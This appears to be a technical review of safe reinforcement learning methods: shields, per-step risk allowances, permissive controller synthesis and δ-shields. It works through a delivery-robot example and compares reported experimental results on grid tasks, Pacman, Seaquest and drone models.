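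The method can also enforce rules about sequences of events, such as "after picking up a diver, the submarine must surface within 30 steps". A small automaton tracks progress through the rule, and its state becomes part of the MDP's state. Breaking the rule then means entering an unsafe state, so the threat calculation stays the same. Adding the automaton makes the MDP larger, and one rule in the grid experiments multiplies the number of states by 22. To compensate, the agent uses each observed move to update its estimates for every automaton state. When Goodall and Belardinelli switched this off, the agent learned slowly and had more accidents.

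The task policy also learns from rejected proposals. Each one gets a value of 0, which discourages the agent from proposing a dangerous action that the shield accepted by mistake earlier in training. The proof that this leads to the best values available under the shield requires non-negative rewards, so it doesn't cover the media-streaming task, where each fast step gives a reward of −1. When every reward is negative, a value of 0 ranks a rejected action above every accepted one.

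### Whether the backup's own risk counts

The safety theorem of Goodall and Belardinelli can fail when the allowances add up to the whole bound c and the backup has some risk of its own, as in the crossing example.

The proof wrongly bounds the probability of an accident before the task policy's last action by the sum of the earlier allowances. The backup may have acted at some of the earlier steps, and no allowance covers an accident that happens while the backup is in control.

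The identity for excess threats gives a correct bound. A step chosen by the backup has an average excess threat of 0. A step chosen by the task policy has an excess threat below its allowance. At the first step, the backup's own risk plus the excess threat equals the threat of whatever the agent does. Therefore

$$\text{risk}\le\max\{\varepsilon_0,\,V_0(s_0)\}+\sum_{t\ge1}\varepsilon_t,$$

where V₀(s₀) is the backup's risk from the start state. If this risk is no larger than the first allowance, the total is at most c and the theorem holds. Maeda and colleagues put the same condition on their baseline. Without it, the true risk can approach twice the bound. For the crossing, the formula gives 0.04 + 9 × 0.005, or 8.5%, and the robot's actual risk was 7.4%.

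The backup's risk must therefore fit within the same bound. A designer can either limit the allowances to the spare risk or make the first allowance at least as large as the backup's risk. Neither option adds a restriction if the backup is perfectly safe from the start.

### What the two learning modes guarantee

Both learning modes look only H steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that if an action's threat reaches the allowance, it does so within those H steps. For the delivery robot with the always-slow backup, H = 1 is enough, because nothing can go wrong after the first step. With the coin-flipping backup, a fast first step has a threat of 0.054 over the whole trip but only 0.030 over five steps. With H = 5 and an allowance of 0.04, either mode would wrongly admit that step.

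Verifying this assumption requires knowing the dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest using prior knowledge or raising H until the agent reaches the desired level of safety. Without prior knowledge, the designer may discover that H is too small only after accidents occur.

For the learned model, they prove a guarantee that depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each state. The shield subtracts a safety margin ε′ from the allowance to make up for errors in the model. The proof then requires

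$$n\ge\frac{2H^2}{\varepsilon'^2}\ln\frac{|S||A|\,(2^{|S|}-2)}{\delta}$$

visits to every pair of state and action, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

This number is enormous even for the delivery robot. With "driving" and "crashed" as its only states, and H = 1, ε′ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the robot needs about 13 million fast steps, which would cause about 130,000 crashes. With H = 10, it needs a hundred times as many steps. Much of the total comes from the generality of the proof. Estimating the crash rate with a standard error of 0.0005 takes about 40,000 fast steps and causes about 400 crashes, which is still a lot for a physical machine.

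The condition also requires visits to the dangerous actions, which an effective shield blocks, so an agent behind the shield can't collect all the data it needs. The rest has to come from other sources, such as old records or a period without the shield, and the guarantee begins only once that data is available.

The theorem subtracts 2δ from the confidence for every step of a run. With δ = 0.01, it guarantees only 80% confidence for a ten-step run and none for an endless one. This deduction is needed only when the program estimates threats by sampling simulated paths. When the program calculates threats exactly from a learned model that is accurate enough, all of the calculations are reliable at once, so a confidence of 1 − δ covers the whole run.

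Without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, its threat estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. The theorem does not bound the number of accidents during learning.

### Carrying unused risk forward

Goodall and Belardinelli found equal allowances too cautious, so their tabular experiments use a running budget that starts at the whole bound. After each step, the method subtracts the probability of an immediate accident from the budget and divides the remainder by the probability of surviving the step.

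This works very well on the delivery robot because the allowance falls exactly as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' risk level does. But the allowances add up to far more than 0.05, so the safety theorem doesn't apply, even with the correction for the backup's risk.

The running budget can fail when harm occurs some steps after its cause. Suppose the robot's brakes fail at the first step with probability 0.04, and the robot then always crashes at the second. The first step has a threat of 0.04, so the shield accepts it. Nothing has crashed yet, so the allowance stays at 0.05. On the other 96% of trips, the robot goes fast five times, which carries a risk of 0.049. Its total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.049, or about 0.087. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues would give the robot with failed brakes a level of 1, which leaves a level of 0.0104 for the other trips, enough for one fast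 step.

### How RECREG performed

Goodall and Belardinelli tested all three modes on four tasks. The table gives the share of episodes that broke the safety rule, averaged over the last 100 episodes of ten training runs.

| Task | Risk bound | Known model | Learned model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Colour bomb, larger grid | 1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
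| Small Pacman | 1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

The excess in the first row is about the size of the standard error, so it may be due to chance. For the colour-bomb task, the bound is 1% in the results but 2.5% in the description of the environment. All three modes would meet the 2.5% bound.

Pacman has more than 8,000 states and was the hardest task for the learning modes. Without a model, the agent broke the rule about ten times as often as the bound allows, although ordinary Q-learning broke it in 60% of episodes. With a learned model, the agent was much safer but collected the food in only about 6% of episodes, whereas the agent with the exact model collected it almost every time. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such shortfalls to the difficulty of estimation and exploration in larger state spaces.

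The averages cover only the end of training, so they don't show how many accidents the agents had while learning. That number matters most to someone who wants to train a physical robot.

The known-model mode also earned more reward than the risk-level method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on the colour-bomb task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the risk-level method having to choose a risk level for every possible next state, which makes learning harder. But RECREG learned with a table of values, while the risk-level method used a neural network trained with PPO. The listed settings also give the risk-level method a starting bound of 1%, although two of the tasks allow 4% and 5%. If that setting applied to every task, part of the difference in reward comes from the stricter limit.

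Checking actions against a learned model slows the agent down. On Pacman, the agent ran at about 2,600 steps per second without a model, 250 with exact calculations on a learned model, and 27 when it estimated each threat from 10,000 simulated paths.

For video games and simulated robots, Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the table with DreamerV3, which learns a neural network model of its environment and trains policies inside it. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shielded agent broke the rule about surfacing with a diver 2.5 times per 10,000 steps. The unshielded agent broke it 18 times per 10,000 steps and scored slightly less. On a simulated navigation task, the shield reduced violations from 5.6% of steps to 0.5%, but the agent reached about a fifth fewer goals. These agents had a fixed allowance of 0.01 at every step, and a *Seaquest* episode can last 27,000 steps, so the results are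 evidence of fewer violations but don't bound the risk over an episode.

### Intervening on excess threat

SAILR, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, hands control to the backup when an action's *excess* threat is above a threshold η. If a crash is certain whatever the agent does, every action has a threat of 1 and an excess threat of 0. SAILR then lets the agent continue and learn, whereas a shield based on threat keeps overriding the agent even though this can't prevent the crash.

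Its safety theorem counts the backup's risk explicitly. With a discount factor β for danger, every shielded policy satisfies

$$\text{discounted danger}\le\hat V(s_0)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\beta},$$

where V̂(s₀) is the *estimated* danger of the backup from the start state. The number σ measures how far the threat estimates may fall short of a consistent upper bound. If they are never more than Δ away from the true threats, σ is at most (1 + β)Δ.

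Suppose a robot has a backup with an estimated danger of 0, and β is 0.9. With perfect estimates, a threshold of 0.005 keeps the robot's danger within 0.05. If the estimates may be off by 0.001, σ can be 0.0019, and the threshold has to drop to 0.0031. An error of 0.001 in each threat therefore uses up almost 0.02 of the 0.05 allowed.

The theorem assumes that the designer already has a value for σ. It doesn't give a confidence level or the number of runs needed to establish that value. But its only requirements for the environment are that the agent can't leave an unsafe state or earn reward there.

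During training, the learner treats every intervention as the end of the run, with a reward of −1. It therefore learns to avoid actions that would trigger the shield. If the resulting policy is within ε of the best possible reward in this modified problem, switching off the shield adds at most ε to the limit on its danger. The learner may pay for this in reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, its policy can fall short of the best safe policy by up to

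$$\frac{2P}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon,$$

where P is the discounted probability that the best safe policy would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.9 and P = 0.5, the first term is 10, as much as any policy can earn. The guarantee on reward is therefore useful only if the best policy seldom needs an action that the shield blocks.

The experiments trained a point-like robot to circle at high speed within a narrow region and a simulated two-legged runner to keep part of its body at a safe height. On the runner, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained methods, and its final policies earned about as much reward as those from Constrained Policy Optimization. A version that used a simple rule based on the runner's predicted height prevented every violation in training, but its policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was turned off. This was probably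 because the rule blocked every action in some states, so the learner couldn't find a permitted one.

### Finding a safe baseline without a model

RECREG and SAILR both need a backup that is fairly safe from the start state. An agent may have accidents while learning this backup from scratch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) derives a formula for a safe baseline in an MDP with unknown transition probabilities.

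In their setting, a run ends when the agent reaches either a goal or a forbidden state, and the bound limits the probability of reaching a forbidden state first. They assume that the agent knows a number of steps within which every run ends. They use two concepts in place of the unknown probabilities. A *proxy set* is a group of states that the agent must pass through before entering a forbidden state. A *safe action* is one that has no chance of leading directly to a forbidden state.

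If the proxy set contains every state next to a forbidden one, and the agent knows a safe action in each, it can avoid danger completely by taking those actions. It can take any action elsewhere. This requires no transition probabilities, but someone has to know which states border on danger and what to do in them. A car already sliding towards a wall may have no safe action left, so the designer would have to extend the forbidden region out from the wall.

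The same knowledge allows a little exploration. For the delivery robot, moving slowly is the safe action at every step. If the robot takes an arbitrary action with probability 0.005 at each of its ten steps, its risk is at most 5% by Boole's inequality, even if every arbitrary action ends in a crash. The robot can then try a fast step on about one trip in twenty and start to learn how dangerous fast steps are.

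Mazumdar and colleagues use a linear programme to seek reward. Its variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and both reward and risk are weighted sums of these numbers. For the robot, a fast step adds 1 to the reward and 0.01 to the risk, so under a 5% risk bound the expected number of fast steps can be at most five.

When the probabilities are uncertain, many learning algorithms plan with the most favourable values that fit the data, because this encourages exploration. Suppose the robot's data are consistent with any crash rate between 0.5% and 1.5%. Planning with 0.5% allows ten fast steps, at a true risk of 9.6%, while the more cautious 1.5% allows about 3.3 steps. Mazumdar and colleagues note that this optimism alone doesn't guarantee safety, and they modify the approach so that the agent satisfies the bound with high confidence both during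 and after learning. In their simulation, an agent given the proxy set learned a better policy than one without it.

### Growing a policy set from data

An agent that already has a safe policy can start with a small set and enlarge it as it learns. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot knows from similar machines that a fast step ends in a crash at most 5% of the time. The robot may then go fast once per trip from the first day. Each trip adds an observation of a fast step, so the upper confidence limit on the crash rate falls and the owner can allow more fast steps per trip.

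If the true rate is 1% and crashes happen about as often as expected, a 95% confidence limit gives roughly these numbers:

| Fast steps allowed per trip | Highest crash rate that keeps the bound | Fast steps observed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 300 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 4,700 |
| 5 | 1.02% | more than 600,000 |

The set grows quickly at first, but the last fast step takes more than a hundred times as much data as the one before. Five fast steps use almost all of the bound, so the owner has to know the crash rate almost exactly. The table assumes that the owner checks the limit only once. Repeated checks give more chances for a misleading result, so each check needs a stricter limit.

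*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to continuous movements. It models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The procedure is:

1. Draw many possible versions of the dynamics from the initial model.
2. Keep only the policies whose expected danger is within a slightly tightened limit in every version.
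3. Among these, choose the policy with the highest predicted reward that also visits sufficiently uncertain situations.
4. Run it, update the model, adjust each version to fit the narrower range of uncertainty, and return to step 2.

The agent stops exploring when no policy in the set would provide enough new information. It then chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward.

With confidence 1 − 2δ, every policy in the set satisfies the limit in every episode, including policies the agent never runs. This is the strongest guarantee of the methods here, but it requires strong assumptions. The noise must be Gaussian, the true dynamics must lie within a known distance of the initial model, and at least one policy must be safe by some margin under all dynamics within a range that the initial model specifies. The limit applies to expected accumulated danger, not directly to the risk.

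A second theorem states that the final set contains every policy that stays within the limit by a certain margin, as long as a continuous path of such policies connects it to the initial safe ones. Some good policies may have no such path. For example, if a car's initial safe policies all pass a rock on the left, the method might never find the safe route on the right, because the steering angles in between lead into the rock.

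The guarantee also requires enough sampled versions for at least one to be close to the truth, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a sample has a chance of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of being close enough in any one variable, then for δ = 0.05 the guarantee requires about 66,000 versions for two variables and 1.5 billion for four, though far fewer were enough in practice.

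In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent stayed within the limit throughout training. An agent that checked safety only against the average prediction broke the limit in both. After initial training on recorded drives, a version with neural networks drove a small race car around an obstacle. Over three training runs, it improved on its starting policy and kept collision costs within the limit. The proof covers Gaussian processes, so the evidence for the neural network version is experimental.

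*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also starts from policies known to be safe. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this method adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted danger to make the agent cautious, and rewards exploration with a bonus whose weight needs careful tuning. The recovery-based method with Gaussian-process models instead checks actions during the run by simulating what would follow. It assumes a safe starting region, so the designer has to know that part of the environment well before the agent can safely learn about the rest.

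## Checking that the set keeps its bound

The proofs behind a threshold rely on conditions that are easy to overlook, such as the limit on the baseline's risk. Even when a proof applies, its threshold is often stricter than necessary. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can avoid both problems by calculating the highest risk of any policy in the finished set.

### The most dangerous policy in the set

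The designer first deletes from the MDP every action that the set doesn't allow. In a state with no secure action, only the fallback action remains. The designer then works backwards from the end of the run, taking the most dangerous remaining action in each state:

$$W_t(s)=\max_{a\in A_t(s)}\Big[p(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

W is 0 in every safe state at the end of the run. Every policy in the set is safe if and only if W₀(s₀) is at most c.

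With the always-slow baseline and a threshold of 0.005, the delivery robot can only go slow, so W is 0 throughout. With a threshold of 0.01, it may also go fast at every step. W is then 0.01 before the last step, 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199 before the ninth, and 0.096 before the first. The value before the first step exceeds the 5% bound, so the set fails the check.

The result also covers policies that randomise or remember the past. The risk of a random choice is an average over its actions, so it can't exceed the risk of the worst one. Memory can't raise the risk above the bound either, because the current state and step determine what can happen next. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version in which an opponent controls part of the environment.

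The check uses neither the baseline nor the threats, so it can expose mistakes in either. In the earlier example of a crossing with a 4% risk followed by nine shortcuts, it gives a maximum risk of 7.4%. The designer can also see from the maximising actions where the risk comes from.

For a set that limits action probabilities, such as a Lyapunov set, the maximum is taken over the permitted mixtures of actions. The highest risk in the robot's Lyapunov set with equal extra costs is exactly 5%. When runs have no fixed horizon, the designer needs an upper bound on W from a method such as interval iteration.

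### Searching for a looser set

A designer can also use the check to find a higher threshold that is still safe. Raising the threshold only adds actions to the lists, so the highest risk never falls. The lists change only when the threshold passes the threat of some action, so a binary search over the threat values finds the highest safe threshold in about 20 checks, even with a million different values.

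With the always-slow baseline, this search doesn't help the robot. The only threats are 0 and 0.01, so the highest risk jumps straight from 0 to 9.6%.

Surprisingly, the coin-flipping baseline does better. Its threats fall as the trip goes on, so a threshold of 0.03 allows the robot to go fast at each of the last five steps but not at the first five. The highest risk of any policy in the set is 4.9%, so the set is safe. Its best policy earns 4.9. The earlier theorem could not justify this threshold because the baseline leaves almost no spare risk.

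The designer can also start with only the safest actions and add others one at a time, repeating the check after each. As with shields built from recorded runs, the result depends on the order. Suppose the robot's route also has a shortcut with a 4.5% chance of a crash. If the designer adds the shortcut first, one fast step would bring the risk to 5.5%, so no fast steps can be added. If the designer adds the fast steps first, five can be added, but the shortcut can't.

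### Permissive controller synthesis

Finding the best combination of actions to allow is known as *permissive controller synthesis*. Dräger and colleagues call a list of allowed actions for each state a *multi-strategy*, and call it sound if every policy that follows it meets the requirement. Each forbidden action incurs a penalty, and the aim is to find a sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty.

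The designer can set higher penalties for forbidding more useful actions. If every penalty is 1, the solution allows as many actions as possible, which may not give the most reward. In the example above, it would choose the five fast steps over the shortcut, even if the shortcut saved an hour. A *dynamic* penalty also accounts for how often the agent would reach the state where an action is forbidden.

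Dräger and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Here, the actions are the items and their risk is the weight. In practice, they use mixed-integer linear programming, which handles yes-or-no decisions along with ordinary numbers. For a risk bound and equal penalties, the programme is

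$$\max\sum_{s,a}y_{s,a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_s\ge\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'}-(1-y_{s,a}),\qquad \sum_a y_{s,a}\ge1,\qquad x_{s_0}\le c.$$

The variable y is 1 if the list allows an action and 0 if it doesn't. The variable x lies between 0 and 1, equals 1 in unsafe states, and is an upper bound on W elsewhere. When y is 0, the first constraint has no effect, so a forbidden action doesn't count towards the risk. The solver finds better lists as it runs, and each one is safe, so a designer can stop it early.

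*Randomised* multi-strategies draw the list at random. For example, the robot's list could always allow fast at five steps and allow it at a sixth with probability 0.104. The robot's risk is then at most 5% however it chooses from these lists, and its best policy earns the full reward of 5. No fixed list achieves both. But randomised multi-strategies are harder to compute, and Dräger and colleagues only approximate the best one.

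*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) uses a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints instead. Every solution gives a safe list, and an agent can then learn within it.

*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the method to transition probabilities known only as ranges. The list must then be safe for every combination of values in those ranges. If a fast step has a crash rate between 0.5% and 1.5%, the robot may go fast at three steps, with a risk of at most 4.4%.

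On four kinds of benchmark, the lists kept between 67% and nearly 100% of the actions in states that offered a choice, while a single policy keeps between 24% and 50%. The computing time depended more on the number of choices than on the number of states. One model with about 113,000 states took three seconds, because all but a few dozen states had only one action. A vehicle model with 567 states, most of which offered several actions, took 43 minutes.

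### What test runs can establish

Without a model, a designer can run a policy many times and count the accidents. If the policy's risk is r, the probability of n runs without an accident is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below a given bound, the designer needs enough accident-free runs that this probability is at most 0.05 when r equals the bound. That takes 59 runs for a bound of 5% and 2,995 for a bound of 0.1%, or about 3 divided by the bound.

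A safe policy can easily fail such a test. A policy with a true risk of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without an accident. If one accident occurs, the designer needs about 4,740 runs in total to reach the same conclusion.

The result applies only to the tested policy. Suppose the robot's set allows both speeds at every step. If the designer tests the always-slow policy 3,000 times, there will be no crashes, but the set also contains a policy that crashes on 9.6% of trips. A learner that starts slow and later discovers that speed earns reward could move to the policy that crashes without leaving the set.

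Testing every policy isn't a good solution either. Even this small set contains 1,024 policies that never randomise, of which 386 are unsafe. If the designer gave each policy 59 test trips, they could expect about eight of the unsafe ones to pass by luck. Larger environments have far too many policies to test.

A more useful test is to train an agent to cause accidents using only the allowed actions. For the delivery robot, such an agent would soon learn to go fast at every step. If the agent causes accidents more often than the bound permits, the set is unsafe. If it doesn't, the set may still be unsafe, because the training may have missed the most dangerous policy. The reliability of any test in a simulator also depends on how accurately the simulator models the real environment.

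### Why δ-shields can break the bound

Some popular shields restrict each action without checking the total. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced the *δ-shield*, which compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. If Θ is the threat with the lowest-risk policy as the baseline, the shield allows action a when

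$$\delta\,\Theta(s,a)\le\min_{a'}\Theta(s,a').$$

With δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it may take any action whose threat is at most twice the lowest, and with δ = 0 it may take any action.

These increases can multiply over a run. Suppose a robot's lowest achievable risk is 1% at the depot, and at each of five junctions it can take a road that doubles this risk. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the first such road, which raises the lowest achievable risk to 2%. At the next junction, the shield compares each action's risk with 2%, so it allows an increase to 4%. If the robot takes all five roads, its risk is at least 32%, although every action passed the test.

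A single action can also break the bound. If the safest action has a risk of 5% and another has a risk of 8%, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, even if the bound is 5%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action, however small the risk. With any δ above 0, the delivery robot could never go fast. Heck and colleagues prove that both kinds of error can occur for any δ and any bound strictly between 0 and 1.

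An *additive* δ-shield instead limits the excess threat of each action to a fixed amount. With a limit of 0.01, the delivery robot may go fast at every step, because the shield limits each excess threat but not their sum. As with the constant threshold, setting the limit to the spare risk divided by the number of steps guarantees the bound.

Jansen and colleagues warned that a series of bad choices could make an accident likely. They suggested judging each action by the risk of the worst behaviour that could follow, but noted that this might leave the agent with no allowed action. That happens to the delivery robot at its first step. Even if it goes slow there, going fast at the other nine steps gives a risk of 8.6%, so neither action meets the 5% bound.

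Their shield still prevented many accidents in the video game Pac-Man, where it looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent, so with three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent won almost no games with or without the shield.

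Shields of this type are still used because they are easy to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that ignores the risk accumulated earlier in the run, and acknowledges that the agent may reach a state where the safety guarantee no longer holds. There, the shield allows only actions close to the safest available.

### How the shields compared in 2026

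Heck and colleagues compared shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery tasks, and a power-management task in which a device serves requests before its battery runs out. In each model, they tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe actions, and an agent that chose actions at random. They used three risk bounds for each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, agent and bound.

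They measured the shielded agent's risk and the share of its proposed actions that the shield allowed. The table shows six of the combinations, with the share of allowed actions in brackets. The last three columns are for the shields built from recorded runs, which check the worst case before allowing anything new.

| Task and agent | Bound | Risk without a shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield | Memoryless shield |
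|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (84%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.044 (84%) |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) | 0.100 (20%) | 0 (2%) |
| Smaller drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) | 0.200 (66%) | 0.054 (24%) |
| Smaller drone task, random | 0.05 | 0.962 | 0.052 (84%) | 0 (72%) | 0 (72%) | 0.006 (75%) |
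| Larger drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) | 0.200 (74%) | 0 (16%) |

The additive δ-shield broke the bound in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the power-management task, the δ-shield never intervened. The online shield kept the greedy agent's risk at 4.7%, within the 5% bound, while allowing about 84% of the agent's actions. Allowing only the safest actions would have allowed 77% of them, so most of the agent's choices were harmless.

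The online shield's risk of 0.047 may not be directly comparable with the δ-shield's 0.479. Heck and colleagues calculated most risks exactly but had to simulate the online shield because it kept changing. The simulated episodes lasted 50 steps, so they probably missed later accidents. In the same task, another simulated shield that allowed every action had a risk of only 0.16, although the agent's exact risk without a shield was 0.479. The offline shield is a better comparison because its risk of 0.050 is exact. The online shield's guarantee is proved, so it doesn't depend on the simulation.

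In some tasks, the safe shields allowed very few of the proposed actions. With a 5% bound in the corridor, the greedy agent could take only 2% of the actions it proposed, or one per 50-step episode. The offline shield accepts any recorded choice that it can safely add, so each risky move the agent proposed must have been enough to break the bound by itself. With a 20% bound, the same shield allowed 97% of the proposed actions.

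With the random agent in the smaller drone task, the offline shield allowed no more than the 72% of actions that were among the safest, even after a million recorded steps. A random agent seldom repeats the same history, so permissions for earlier histories rarely apply. The memoryless shield did slightly better with this agent, but much worse with the greedy agent. The δ-shield sometimes did better than the offline shield too. In the larger drone task with a bound of 0.2, it allowed the greedy agent 92% of its actions and happened to stay within the bound.

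Heck and colleagues didn't report reward, and a high share of allowed actions doesn't necessarily mean high reward. If a shield allows 99% of actions but blocks the one that completes the delivery, the agent may get no reward.

### Running costs

The δ-shields handled 2,200 to 3,000 proposals per second, including simulator time. The offline shield handled 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800. The δ-shields needed at most 14 megabytes of extra memory, while the online shield needed 72 to 432.

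Long episodes slow the online shield because it has to store and check longer histories. In the smaller drone task, its speed fell from 2,200 proposals per second with ten-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. The shield became faster with experience because it blocked fewer new choices and so needed fewer updates. At 300 proposals per second, each decision takes about three milliseconds, which is fast enough for many robots.

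The offline shield also needs recorded runs before it becomes useful. With a bound of 0.2, it usually approached its final share of allowed actions after about 40,000 steps, or 800 episodes, though the greedy agent in the smaller drone task needed more steps.
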